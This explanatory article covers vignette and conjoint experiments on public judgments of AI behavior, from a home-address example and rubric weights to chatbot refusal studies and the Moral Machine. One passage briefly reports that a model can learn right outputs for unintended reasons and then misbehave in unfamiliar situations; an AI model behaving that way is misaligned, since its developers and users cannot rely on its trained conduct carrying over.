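# Vignette experiments on what drives public verdicts on AI behavior

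## Verdicts, features and weights: what these experiments measure

In a vignette experiment, people read short descriptions of hypothetical cases and judge each one, while the researcher varies chosen details between cases or between readers. If judgments shift when only one detail changes, that detail mattered. Sociologists and psychologists have used the method for decades to study norms and values. More recently, researchers have used it to learn what the public thinks AI assistants such as ChatGPT should do when a request could serve a good or a bad purpose.

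Companies that build AI assistants can use findings about what drives public verdicts on AI behavior. They write down how their models should behave, train the models to follow that text and grade the results against it. Public approval of the text is weak evidence that people will approve of the behavior it calls for in a particular conversation, although asking people about the text is inexpensive.

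### Endorsing a principle and judging a case

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?*, surveyed 1,756 adults in the United States and 1,800 in Germany in March 2024. Respondents rated the importance of several criteria in choosing an AI service, from 1 (not important at all) to 7 (very important). Accuracy and reliability averaged 6.02 in the United States and 5.14 in Germany. Safety, defined in the questionnaire as measures against illegal, dangerous or harmful content, averaged 5.65 and 5.29. Support was lower in both countries for reducing bias, and lowest for having AI promote an aspirational view of society.

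Respondents rated each criterion on its own scale, so they could give accuracy and safety a 7 each without considering what an assistant should do when the accurate answer is dangerous, as a correct home address sometimes is. The 0.37-point gap between the two American averages doesn't show how they would resolve that conflict either, because someone who rates accuracy a little higher in general has not agreed that a stalker should get the right address. The survey is good evidence on how the two countries differ, which was its purpose, and Jungherr and Rauchfleisch themselves call for experiments on how people respond to concrete interventions.

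Political scientists knew about this gap long before AI assistants existed. In *Fundamental Principles of Democracy*, Prothro and Grigg (1960) interviewed registered voters in two university towns, Ann Arbor, Michigan, and Tallahassee, Florida. They asked whether voters agreed with general statements, such as that every citizen should have an equal chance to influence government policy. They also asked about applications, such as whether only well-informed people should vote in a city referendum, or whether a city should bar a Communist from running for mayor. Agreement reached 98 percent on some questions, but the consensus extended only to "a few general and vague formulations".

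Prothro and Grigg counted an answer as correct if it followed from the general principle. By that standard, a voter who endorsed equal influence and then wanted to restrict who could vote in the referendum had contradicted himself. But they allowed that one could argue well for the "incorrect" answers, and the voter may have been more consistent than he looks. The referendum question raised how much voters know, which the principle had left out, and he gave it some weight. Difficult requests to an AI assistant often also raise a consideration that the general principle leaves out.

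People can also agree on a word and differ over its meaning. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analyzed answers from 1,500 people in 75 countries who described in their own words the core principles an AI model should follow. Truthfulness came up in 49 percent of the answers, more than twice as often as any other value, but some of these respondents wanted sourced claims, some expert opinion, and some unpopular views. Of the 11 percent who mentioned guardrails (limits on what a model will say or help with), 65 percent asked for them and 23 percent rejected them. Respondents also attached conditions to their principles, such as no abusive language unless the user expressly asks for it, which brings those principles closer to judgments about cases.

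OpenAI accepts much of this about its own rules. Its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that "be honest" is a good value but not a complete decision procedure, and that the meaning of "helpful and safe" depends heavily on context. It compares the rules to a constitution, which needs case law because its drafters cannot foresee every case.

Researchers nevertheless use endorsement as a test. In *Beyond Preferences* (2026), 50 participants each read six principles from two AI constitutions, which are sets of written principles for a model. They said whether they agreed with each one and whether it would suit the American population. A constitution could do very well on this test, and grading criteria derived from it could still produce verdicts that the same 50 people would reject.

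### One request in eight versions

Suppose that someone asks an assistant how to find a particular person's home address. A researcher might write the case up like this:

> A 35-year-old user asks an AI assistant how to find a stranger's home address. The user says they want to return a wallet the stranger left on a bus. The worst likely result would be an unwelcome visit.

This is a *vignette*, a short description of a case written so that chosen details can vary. Each detail that varies is a *feature*, and the values it takes are its *levels*. The example has three features with two levels each, which gives eight cases. The stated intent is either to return lost property or to confront the person, the possible harm is either an unwelcome visit or physical danger, and the requester is either 35 or 15 years old.

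| Case | Stated intent | Severity of possible harm | Requester's age |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Return lost property | Unwelcome visit | 35 |
| 2 | Return lost property | Unwelcome visit | 15 |
| 3 | Return lost property | Physical danger | 35 |
| 4 | Return lost property | Physical danger | 15 |
| 5 | Confrontation | Unwelcome visit | 35 |
| 6 | Confrontation | Unwelcome visit | 15 |
| 7 | Confrontation | Physical danger | 35 |
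| 8 | Confrontation | Physical danger | 15 |

A respondent's *verdict* is their judgment of what the assistant did, or should do, in one of these cases. The researcher can ask respondents to choose whether the assistant should help or decline, or to rate, for instance, how appropriate it was for the assistant to explain how to search public records.

Most people would presumably help in case 1 and refuse in case 8. The cases between them are harder. In case 3, an adult with a kind purpose asks for an address, but sharing it could put someone in physical danger. In case 6, a teenager wants a confrontation, and the worst likely result is an unwelcome visit. Two people who both believe that an assistant should be helpful but not harmful can disagree about either case.

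Researchers also cannot assume that any of the three features matters, even intent, which seems the most likely to. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) found that whether the motive was benign or malicious made almost no difference to how 480 participants, playing the user, rated an assistant's replies.

### Weights that nobody wrote down

A *model specification* is a developer's published document on how its models should behave; OpenAI's Model Spec is one. A *rubric* is a written set of criteria by which a person or another model grades an assistant's behavior, and developers can derive rubrics from a specification. (OpenAI also uses the phrase "decision rubrics" for guidance to the model itself in gray areas, such as a list of reasons to prefer reversible actions.)

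Documents like these are seldom written as formulas. *SIGMA* (2026) includes a specification under which a model should weigh a harm's probability, severity and reversibility, the number of people it would affect, and whether the model would be its proximate or distal cause. The model must also consider the educational, emotional and economic value of answering. The passage gives no numbers for any of these factors. A further rule forbids refusal when a request has an obvious legitimate purpose and its misuse is unlikely and not severe. This rule probably settles case 1. In case 3 the purpose is just as legitimate, but the possible harm is severe, so the rule does not apply and the model must still weigh the factors.

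Yet anyone who applies such a text to cases ends up with weights, whether or not its writers chose them. The *weight* of a feature is how much a verdict, or a rubric's score, changes when that feature changes. A researcher can measure it without knowing anyone's intentions, by having a grader use the rubric to score the same response, such as directions for searching public records, in two cases that differ in a single fact.

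Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 10, the response gets 9 in case 1 and 4 in case 3. Only the severity of the harm differs between those cases, so severity has a weight of −5 for a 35-year-old returning lost property. If the response also gets 9 in case 2, the requester's age has no weight when the intent is kind and the harm slight. If it gets 2 in case 5 and 1 in case 7, the same change in severity lowers the score by only 1, because the wish for a confrontation has already brought it near the bottom of the scale. When the effect of one feature depends on the level of another, researchers call this an *interaction*.

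The same exercise shows what happens when a rubric omits a feature. If the rubric never mentions age and the grader applies it literally, age has a weight of zero, and the grader treats a 15-year-old like an adult. If the grader privately thinks that children need more protection, age gets a weight that the rubric doesn't state. The weights therefore depend on the grader as well as the rubric.

Some rubrics include numbers that can be mistaken for weights in the sense used here. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) had about 1,000 people rate criteria for good replies to particular prompts, from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this). In one prompt, a manager who thinks women are too emotional for leadership asks how to avoid hiring them without getting sued, and one criterion is that the reply should warn of the legal risks. In the fuller of the two scoring methods, each criterion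 that a reply satisfies contributes its average rating times the fourth root of its number of raters. A criterion with 16 raters therefore counts twice as much as one with the same average and a single rater.

These points depend on what the reply contains. They set how much a legal warning adds to the score of an answer to that manager. Because each rubric applies to only one prompt, the points don't show how the same answer's score would change if the person asking were a lawyer preparing a discrimination claim. Measuring the weight of a fact about the requester still requires changing that fact and grading again.

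The printed points also predicted verdicts only moderately well. When Hitzig and colleagues tested the rubrics on new replies, individual raters preferred the higher-scored reply a little over 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. The scores matched the crowd's averaged ranking more often, on about three pairs in four. Some of the error in predicting individual raters is unavoidable because they disagreed with one another.

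### The same verdicts for different reasons

If endorsement of principles is weak evidence, a developer can compare verdicts instead. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports such a comparison. About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible responses to each of a series of prompts, and a reasoning model ranked the same responses by applying the Model Spec. On average, people agreed with the model about 80 percent of the time. This is better evidence than endorsement of a principle because participants judged actual responses. OpenAI cautions, however, that the Model Spec leaves much open, so the result depends on which model interprets it; that the model had already been trained on data about human preferences; and that participants did not weigh trade-offs between principles.

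Even with better interpretation of the Model Spec, a high rate of agreement would not show that the public's verdicts and the model's depend on the same features. A public that judges only by intent would have the assistant help in cases 1 to 4 and decline in cases 5 to 8. Under a rubric based only on severity, the assistant should help in cases 1, 2, 5 and 6 and decline in the rest. The two agree in cases 1, 2, 7 and 8, where the purpose is kind and the harm slight, or the purpose hostile and the harm grave. If those four cases make up 80 of the 100 requests in a test set, the rate of agreement is 80 percent. If all eight cases are equally frequent, it is 50 percent. Nothing suggests that OpenAI's participants and its model diverged in this way, but 80 percent agreement does not rule it out.

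The same rate can also come from a different disagreement. Suppose the public would have the assistant decline only when the intent is hostile and the harm grave, while under the rubric it should decline when either is true. Both now give intent and severity equal importance, but the rubric is stricter. They again agree only in cases 1, 2, 7 and 8. A developer who saw only the rate would not know whether to change which facts count or to have the assistant help more readily.

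Hitzig and colleagues similarly note that when people rank one reply above another, its length, nuance, specificity or confidence could each explain the choice. OpenAI describes a parallel problem in training, where a model can produce the right outputs for unintended reasons and then misbehave in situations unlike those it trained on. A rubric that matches public verdicts on familiar requests for the wrong reasons is liable to fail in the same way, once a request combines intent and severity differently from the familiar ones. A developer has to compare the rubric's weights with the public's to find this out beforehand.

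Researchers differ on how to find the public's weights. Some randomize many features at once and estimate the average effect of each, called the average marginal component effect (AMCE). Others change one feature at a time and compare verdicts on two otherwise identical cases. Still others study realistic cases, because people may judge a full conversation differently from a few assembled facts. The most direct approach is to ask people how much each consideration should count.

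## The case for varying many features at once

A person deciding whether an assistant should help find a stranger's address considers the purpose, the danger and the requester's age together. Researchers who vary many features at once argue that an experiment should also present these features together.

The sociologist Peter Rossi created one version of this method, the *factorial survey*, in which respondents rate vignettes that combine the levels of several features. The entry *Factorial survey* traces the idea to Rossi's adviser, Paul Lazarsfeld, whose comments on Rossi's dissertation discussed describing fictitious families to respondents. In a 1974 study of social standing, Rossi varied the education and occupation of both spouses, so that one household might pair a college-educated architect with an artist who had finished only high school. Among real couples, education and occupation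 tend to go together, so it is hard to tell which confers status. A researcher who invents the couples can vary the two independently.

Marketing researchers independently developed nearly the same design. Paul Green and Vithala Rao introduced *conjoint analysis* in 1971, and companies now use it widely to forecast demand and develop products. In a *conjoint experiment*, the researcher randomizes several features of each profile at once, and respondents rate the profiles or choose between them. The profiles might be two phones that differ in price, screen and battery. Analysts usually started from a model of how consumers decide, so the accuracy of their estimates depended on that model.

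Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto (2014), in *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis*, proved that if a researcher randomizes the features, and a few other assumptions hold, comparing averages gives the causal effect of each feature. The result holds whether respondents weigh every fact, decide on a single one or settle for the first acceptable option, so the researcher doesn't need to assume how they decide.

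They complained that many ordinary survey experiments change several things at once. One well-known study of attitudes to immigration changed an immigrant's face, name and country of origin in a news article. Readers reacted differently, but nobody could tell which change they had reacted to, or whether they had guessed at the immigrant's education or religion. A vignette about a request for someone's address has the same problem if one version of the request comes from a worried father and the other from an angry former husband.

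A researcher can avoid bundling several changes together by changing only a word or two. Hainmueller did this in an earlier experiment that asked some people about "low-skilled" immigrants and others about "high-skilled" ones. But each such experiment measures only one effect, and the fixed cost of a survey is high. People may also judge a fact differently when they see it alone than when they weigh it against others.

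Hainmueller and colleagues add two further arguments. A conjoint experiment measures each feature's effect on the same verdict, so a researcher can compare the effects on one scale and learn, for instance, that age matters half as much as intent. Also, a respondent who sees eight facts about a candidate has several socially acceptable reasons for any answer, which should make people less guarded about sensitive facts such as race.

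### Building the experiment

The researcher first chooses the features and their levels. Suppose the address vignette keeps its three features (intent, severity and age) and gains a fourth, the requester's occupation, which can be shop assistant, student or police officer. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 combinations. The researcher would remove the four that contain a 15-year-old police officer, leaving 20.

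Removing combinations narrows what the experiment can show. The effect of being a police officer can now be measured only among 35-year-olds, and the effect of age only among shop assistants and students. Hainmueller and colleagues asked American adults which of two immigrants to admit, and allowed only immigrants with some college education to be doctors, research scientists, programmers or financial analysts. They could therefore measure the effect of having little schooling only among janitors, waiters and others in the unrestricted jobs, so they estimated it within each of those jobs and averaged the results. A researcher who wants to avoid this restriction can keep the odd combinations but make them rare.

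For each vignette, software then draws a level for every feature. In the simplest version, it draws each level independently. It can also shuffle the order of the facts so that none has the advantage of always coming first.

Respondents usually judge several vignettes each, by rating them or by choosing between two. In their experiment on presidential candidates, Hainmueller and colleagues asked for both ratings and choices. They showed 311 people six pairs of candidates who differed in eight attributes, including religion, income, education and age. The two measures mostly agreed. Being a Mormon rather than having no religion lowered a candidate's rating by 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the chance of winning a pairing by 14 percentage points. But candidates who earned $5.1 million got slightly lower ratings than those who earned $32,000, even though they won about as often.

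The choice of measure matters more for verdicts on an AI assistant than it did there. Someone who would refuse two requests can still pick the less bad one, so forced choices show how people rank requests but not where they would stop helping. A developer who wants to know whether a rubric is too strict needs ratings, or a plain question about whether the assistant should help.

Each feature's effect is easy to estimate. For intent, the researcher subtracts the average verdict on vignettes with a kind intent from the average on those with a hostile one. Because the software drew the other features independently, both groups contain the same mix of ages, harms and occupations, apart from chance differences. A single regression of the verdict on indicators for every level gives all the differences. If the researcher has excluded some combinations, the regression also needs terms for the linked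 features.

### The average marginal component effect

This subtraction estimates the AMCE, which Hainmueller and colleagues define as the average change in the verdict when one feature changes level, averaged over the other features and over respondents. For vignettes that people judge one at a time, the formula is

AMCE(t₁, t₀) = Σₛ [ E Y(t₁, s) − E Y(t₀, s) ] × p(s)

Here Y is the verdict, t₁ and t₀ are two levels of the feature, and E is the average over respondents. The letter s stands for one combination of all the other features, and the sum runs over every combination. The last term, p(s), is how often that combination occurs. A list of these frequencies is called a *profile distribution*. When respondents choose between two profiles, s also includes the other profile's features.

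Suppose that, in the original eight cases, the following percentages of respondents would have the assistant help.

| Stated intent and requester's age | Unwelcome visit | Physical danger | Effect of severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return lost property, 35 | 90 | 50 | −40 |
| Return lost property, 15 | 80 | 40 | −40 |
| Confrontation, 35 | 30 | 10 | −20 |
| Confrontation, 15 | 25 | 5 | −20 |

If all four rows are equally common, the AMCE of severity is −30 percentage points. If nine requests in ten have the kind purpose, it is −38, although no respondent has changed their mind. Hainmueller and colleagues see this as an advantage because a researcher can set the distribution to match the real world, whereas an ordinary experiment fixes the circumstances implicitly. They also warn that a researcher could choose frequencies that exaggerate a favored result, so they recommend making all combinations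 equally common unless there is a strong reason not to, and stating the choice either way. Whether any such average describes what the public wants is a separate dispute.

The table also contains an interaction between severity and purpose. Severity counts for 40 points when the purpose is kind and 20 when it is hostile. Researchers can estimate interactions from the same data by repeating the subtraction within each level of the second feature. In the immigration experiment, doctors had a 22-point advantage over janitors when the immigrant had no plans to look for work. When the immigrant already had a contract with an employer, the advantage was 7 points, too small to distinguish from chance. Respondents may have used the profession to guess who would need public benefits.

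The estimate equals the average marginal component effect (AMCE) only under certain assumptions. One is randomization, which the researcher guarantees by programming the survey correctly. Another is that every combination over which the effect is averaged has some chance of appearing.

The design also assumes no carryover between tasks, so a respondent would give the same verdict on a vignette whatever came before or after it. Carryover could occur if, for example, a request from someone returning a wallet looked more innocent after four requests from people who want a confrontation. Hainmueller and colleagues checked for this by estimating effects separately for each of the five pairs that a respondent judged. The penalty for needing an interpreter rather than speaking fluent English ranged from 13 to 19 points, against 16 overall, and the differences were no larger than chance would produce.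 A researcher who finds carryover can use only each person's first task, but this discards most of the data.

When respondents compare profiles, the researcher must also assume that swapping the left and right profiles would not change the choice. The researcher can check this by testing whether a feature has a different effect on the left than on the right.

The estimate's uncertainty has to account for repeated answers from the same person. Someone who cares greatly about intent will show it in every verdict, so eight verdicts from one person are less informative about the public than one verdict from each of eight people. Hainmueller and colleagues therefore recommend clustering standard errors (the typical size of the error that chance introduces into an estimate) by respondent, which allows for any correlation among one person's answers. Clustering also accounts for the perfect opposition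 between the two outcomes in a forced choice, where choosing one profile means rejecting the other.

### Four effects for the price of one

The practical case for this design is that every verdict provides information on every feature. Suppose that 500 respondents judge 8 vignettes each, which gives 4,000 verdicts, and that the verdicts have a standard deviation of 0.5. That is the largest value possible when the only answers are help (1) and decline (0). For a feature with two levels, the researcher compares 2,000 verdicts with 2,000 others. Before clustering, the standard error is

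√(0.25/2,000 + 0.25/2,000) ≈ 0.016

or 1.6 percentage points. It is the same for all the two-level features in the vignette, whether there are four of them or ten.

Suppose the researcher instead splits the same 4,000 verdicts among four studies that each vary one feature. Each study has 500 verdicts per level, and the standard error doubles to 0.032. Getting back to 0.016 would take 4,000 verdicts per study, or 16,000 in all. By the usual standards (a 5 percent significance level and an 80 percent chance of detection), the smallest effect an experiment can detect is about 2.8 standard errors. That is 4.4 percentage points for the combined experiment and about 8.9 for each separate study.

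Interactions take more data to estimate. To find out whether severity counts for less when the intent is hostile, the researcher has to compare four groups of 1,000 verdicts, and the standard error is √(4 × 0.25/1,000), again 0.032. The experiment would easily detect the 20-point interaction in the table above but would probably miss one of 5 points. But the four separate studies could not estimate either interaction, because each one holds the other features fixed. Estimating many interactions precisely takes a very large experiment, such as the Moral Machine, in which people around the world judged dilemmas for self-driving cars.

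Adding levels to a feature also reduces precision, although adding features does not. If a feature has seven equally common levels, only two-sevenths of the verdicts can be used to compare any two of them, and the standard error rises to 0.030.

Clustering usually raises these figures somewhat. The increase depends mainly on how much the feature's effect varies between respondents, since a respondent who is lenient about everything raises both averages equally. If the effect of intent had a standard deviation of 20 points across respondents, the standard error in the example would rise from 0.016 to about 0.018. The calculation also holds only if people read a vignette with ten features as carefully as one with three.

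### Full and fractional designs

In a full factorial design, every combination of levels can appear, and the number of combinations grows quickly as attributes are added. The candidates in the experiment by Hainmueller and colleagues had eight attributes, which gave 186,624 possible profiles. Respondents rated only 3,466 of them, but this did not harm the estimates because each level of each attribute still appeared hundreds of times. Researchers without software to generate vignettes used to pick a small, balanced subset of combinations in advance, which is called a fractional design, and some still do.

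Fang, Wen and Lee (2026), in *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?*, asked 727 people in the United States whether a writer ought to disclose the use of AI. Each person read one vignette, taking the role of either the text's reader or its writer, and answered yes or no. Four features concerned how the writer had used AI, and each could be high or low. *Replaceability* was whether the writer could have produced similar work without AI, *effortfulness* was how much work the writer put in, *intentionality* was how deliberately the writer steered the AI, and *directness* was how much of the AI's text went into the final version. These features have 16 combinations, and Fang and colleagues used 8 of them in a Resolution IV design. The standard way to construct such a design is to keep the combinations in which an even number of features is high.

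| Replaceability | Effortfulness | Intentionality | Directness |
|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | low |
| low | low | high | high |
| low | high | low | high |
| low | high | high | low |
| high | low | low | high |
| high | low | high | low |
| high | high | low | low |
| high | high | high | high |

Each feature is high in half the rows, and within those rows every other feature is high half the time, so a researcher can still tell the four separate effects apart. But each two-way interaction is indistinguishable from one other. For example, replaceability and effortfulness have the same level in the first two rows and the last two, and so do intentionality and directness. In the other four rows, the levels differ within both pairs. If people demand disclosure especially often in the first two and last two rows, they may be responding to whether replaceability and effortfulness match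 or to whether intentionality and directness match, and no number of additional respondents would reveal which.

Fang and colleagues used a Resolution IV fraction, in which the effect of each of the four features is mixed up only with the interaction of the other three, which is usually small. They write in a footnote that the separate effects may be confounded with two-way interactions, but that is true of coarser, Resolution III fractions. Testing only a fraction of the 16 combinations did little harm, because they were not looking for interactions among these features, but it also had little benefit. With 727 people answering one question each, using all 16 would have given about the same precision for each separate effect and kept the interactions distinguishable.

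Fang and colleagues tested only a fraction of the possible feature combinations, but their main results still hold. Among people who judged as readers, high directness multiplied the odds of calling disclosure necessary by about 2.6, high replaceability roughly halved them, and high intentionality cut them by about 70 percent. The effect of intentionality depended on the respondent's role, which the experiment could show because it varied role independently of the other features. Fang and colleagues conclude that intentionality moved readers and writers in opposite directions. But going by the reported standard errors, the increase among writers is only about as large as its likely error, so it is safer to say that intentionality mattered to readers and that its effect on writers is uncertain.

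Effort had no detectable effect, which surprised the researchers. But the estimate is imprecise because each person gave only one verdict. The 95 percent confidence interval for readers runs from a 45 percent reduction in the odds to a 62 percent increase, so effort could still have a substantial effect.

### Experiments on chatbots

A larger set of verdicts makes a null result more informative. Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, asked 300 American ChatGPT users to judge 30 vignettes each about a company sharing their conversations. They built the vignettes on contextual integrity, the theory that people judge a flow of information by who receives it, what it contains and on what terms it moves. Seven features varied:

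- the recipient (seven levels, including a hospital, an insurance company and a big tech company)
- the recipient's location (the United States, the European Union or China)
- the purpose (eight levels, from studying the risks of AI to personalizing advertising)
- the content (five levels, such as conversations about health)
- whether anyone had asked for the user's consent, merely informed the user, or done neither
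- whether the conversations were anonymized
- whether personally identifying information was removed

That makes 10,080 combinations, more than the 9,000 vignettes that respondents judged. Respondents rated how appropriate each use was and how much it would concern them. Tran and colleagues expected more concern about insurers and tech companies, but the recipient, purpose and content made no detectable difference. Respondents rated sharing with a big tech company 1.3 points more appropriate than sharing with a hospital, on a 100-point scale, with a standard error of 1.1. The confidence interval runs from about −1 to 3, so the experiment had enough data to rule out a large preference for hospitals among these respondents.

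The terms of sharing did matter. Leaving users uninformed, rather than asking for consent in advance, lowered appropriateness by 4.2 points. Leaving in personal information lowered it by 2.0, and failing to anonymize by 1.4. These effects are also small relative to the ratings' mean of 37.6 and standard deviation of 31. Respondents may have objected to nearly all sharing, as Tran and colleagues suggest. They may also have begun to skim as they read thirty near-identical paragraphs, which would shrink every effect, including that of the recipient. The null result for location is less certain because the published appropriateness estimates for China and the European Union duplicate two of the estimates for recipients, apparently by mistake. However, the ratings of concern, which don't have this problem, also show no effect of location.

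Some features of an assistant's behavior, such as how often it refuses, belong to a whole conversation, so a researcher cannot randomize them separately for each vignette. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, had 599 Americans each read 18 questions with an AI's answers, some correct and some false. For 478 of these people, the AI refused to answer either 2 or 4 of the questions. Half of this group saw refusals with no explanation, and the other half saw refusals with a short explanation, for example that the AI had found conflicting information.

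When refusals were rare, an explanation raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91 on a five-point scale. When refusals were frequent, it raised satisfaction only from 1.24 to 1.41, which could be due to chance. The difference between the two effects was statistically significant. Zheng and colleagues had already found that people prefer explained refusals to blunt ones. But a researcher who tested explanations at only one frequency could have found either gain without knowing that its size depended on the frequency. This is why advocates of combined designs object to studying features one at a time.

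The null results are just as relevant to a developer. People found each bare refusal no more annoying when refusals were frequent than when they were rare. They did not think an AI that sometimes refused was more accurate or more confident when it did answer. Their overall opinion of the AI, averaged from 13 ratings of qualities such as competence and trustworthiness, did not differ detectably among the groups. This comparison is fairly precise, but it could have missed differences of up to about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. However, people who strongly disliked uncertainty rated the AI that never refused more favorably. Whenever the AI in this experiment refused, it said it didn't know the answer, so the results provide little evidence about how people judge an assistant that could help but declines because of possible harm.

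*Not warm or cold, but appropriate*, by Lianshan Zhang and Mei Yin Zhao in the journal *Computers in Human Behavior*, varied the severity of harm, a chatbot's manner and its moral advice. Dolan (2026) describes the design in *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence*. The 447 participants were recruited in China, and most were young, urban and well educated. Each first chatted for about six minutes with a chatbot that was either warm or formal and businesslike. The participant then read a moral dilemma in which lives were or were not at stake, and the chatbot recommended either accepting a smaller harm to prevent a greater one or refusing to cause any harm. The design has eight combinations of these features, with about 56 people in each.

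Whether the chatbot was warm or businesslike had little effect by itself on how capable of moral judgment or feeling people thought it was, but it mattered in combination with the severity of the dilemma. When no lives were at stake, people generally trusted the warm chatbot more and thought it more capable of moral emotion. In life-or-death cases, they attributed more moral agency and emotion to the businesslike one, particularly when it recommended the trade-off. An experiment with only mild dilemmas would have suggested that warmth helps.

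Dolan gives the direction of these results but not their size, and the sample of 447 people is small for the more complex one. The standard error is about 0.19 standard deviations of the rating for a two-way interaction and 0.38 for a pattern that depends on manner, severity and recommendation together. The study would reliably detect such a three-way pattern only if it were about one standard deviation in size, so the reversal between mild and severe cases is better supported than the special role of the trade-off. Both results concern what people think of the chatbot's mind and whether they trust it, which may differ from whether they think its recommendation was right.

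## The Moral Machine: the largest experiment of this kind

The chatbot studies had hundreds of participants each. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) collected 39.6 million verdicts from 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories on what a self-driving car should do when a fatal crash is unavoidable. With so much data, chance hardly affects the average results. Critics have instead asked who took part, which answers the experiment allowed, and whether such crashes matter.

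### Thirteen crashes at a time

The team launched the Moral Machine in June 2016 as a public website, part survey and part game, and later offered it in ten languages. In one dilemma, a car's brakes have failed. If it stays on course, it will kill two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal. If it swerves, it will kill the man, woman and boy riding in it. Players clicked on the outcome they preferred.

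Each dilemma set one group of one to five characters against another. Software drew the characters from 20 types, including a girl, a pregnant woman, a male doctor, a homeless person, a criminal and a dog. Players saw 13 dilemmas per session. One was entirely random, and the other 12 included two on each of six features: species, number, age, fitness, gender and social status. A purely random draw would seldom have set a group of men against a group of women, so assigning two dilemmas to each feature ensured enough data on all six.

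The software also randomized three facts in those 12 dilemmas: which group would survive if the car did nothing, whether one group was inside the car, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. This produced about 26 million possible dilemmas, so a player was very unlikely to see the same one twice.

Awad and colleagues then estimated an AMCE for each of the nine features. In this study, the AMCE is the difference between the two sides' chances of survival. The table lists the features from largest effect to smallest.

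| Feature | Spared more often | Spared less often |
|---|---|---|
| Species | Humans | Pets |
| Number | The larger group | The smaller group |
| Age | The young | The elderly |
| Law | People crossing legally | People crossing illegally |
| Social status | Higher status | Lower status |
| Fitness | The fit | The less fit |
| Gender | Women | Men |
| Position | Pedestrians | Passengers |
| Intervention | Those who survive if the car stays on course | Those who survive if it swerves |

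The effect of age was 49 percentage points. Because one side had to die in every dilemma, this means players spared the younger side roughly three times in four. In dilemmas between single characters, a girl was 15 points more likely to survive than an adult man or woman.

Preferences differed little by age, education, gender, income, politics or religion. This part of the analysis covered 492,921 players who had answered questions about themselves, and none of these traits divided them into groups with opposite preferences. Men and women both tended to spare women, for example, though the tendency was stronger among women.

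Countries differed more. Awad and colleagues grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 players by how similar their preferences were, which produced three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe; the Eastern includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia; and the Southern consists of Latin America, France and some places with French ties. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. Southern players also had stronger preferences for sparing women and fit people, and a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets. The preference for sparing people who were crossing legally was about the same in all three clusters, but within each cluster, players from richer countries with stronger legal institutions tended to be less willing to spare jaywalkers.

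### Who played

The main risk of error was an unrepresentative sample, because anyone could play. Among players who gave their details, only 27 percent were women, and most were in their twenties or thirties and had been to college. Chance was a smaller risk, since the standard error of the age effect is less than a tenth of a percentage point.

To check how much this mattered, Awad and colleagues reweighted the American players to match the American Community Survey, a large government survey, on gender, age, income and education. The direction and order of the effects stayed the same, except for the small preference about passengers and pedestrians. But this reweighting corrects only for those four characteristics, and people who seek out a game about fatal crashes may think differently from others who match them on all four.

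Awad and colleagues also point out that the results fit earlier research on cultural differences. The more a country's answers to the World Values Survey differed from those of the United States, the more its players' choices tended to differ from American players' choices (a correlation of 0.49). Random clicking would not produce that pattern. But the pattern would still appear if, for example, players everywhere were more willing to rank lives than other people in their countries, and every country's effects would then be too large.

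### What the public prefers and what policy should be

Awad and colleagues called the preferences for sparing humans, more lives and the young possible "building blocks" for discussion, though policymakers might reject them. They did not propose to program cars by majority vote, and they warned against treating their data as the final word on what societies want. They argued for consulting the public because people may refuse to buy self-driving cars, or to share the road with them, if the cars follow rules they find offensive.

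Awad and colleagues compared their results with the rules that a German government commission on automated driving had proposed in 2017. The commission's rule 7 puts human life above animal life, as the players did. Rule 9 leaves open whether a car may sacrifice a few people to save many, which most players supported. It also forbids any distinction by personal features such as age, and the players disagreed with that. Awad and colleagues accepted that a government could side with the commission, but argued that it would then have to explain its reasons and expect a strong backlash the first time a car sacrificed a child.

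Some later researchers have been less careful to distinguish popular answers from right ones. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) argues that machine-learning researchers are mistaken to use such dilemmas as benchmarks for whether an algorithm acts ethically. *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (2026) identifies the same assumption in work that puts the dilemmas to language models and treats humanlike answers as morally sound. *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* (2025), for instance, applies the nine measures to language models. The models' answers vary substantially with their design and training, so these studies are not replications of the human results.

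### When people can choose equality

A player who believed that a car should ignore gender could not say so. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested how much this mattered by asking 2,352 people in the United States and Britain how to program self-driving cars, one feature at a time. One group had to choose between, for instance, saving men and saving women. A second group could also choose to treat both equally.

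In the first group, 87.7 percent would save the women, while 97.9 percent of the second group chose equal treatment. About 80 percent of the second group also wanted equal treatment for children and the elderly, and equality was its most common answer to every question except whether to save more lives or fewer. Bigman and Gray had assigned people to the groups at random, so the option to choose equal treatment must explain the difference. The first group's answers closely matched those of the Moral Machine, which suggests that the lack of this option could have hidden a preference for equality there too.

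The two percentages are compatible. Someone who thinks gender should not count but has to pick a side needs a tiebreaker, and most people used the same one. A forced choice can therefore show a strong effect for a feature that most respondents would give no weight.

In a reply published alongside the critique, Awad and colleagues noted that every dilemma varied at least two features, so a player who thought age irrelevant could have decided by another feature, such as who was crossing legally. If millions had done this, the effect of age would have disappeared. That is true, but players would have had to work out a policy and stick to it over 13 dilemmas, and Awad and colleagues conceded that players could not state a preference for equality outright.

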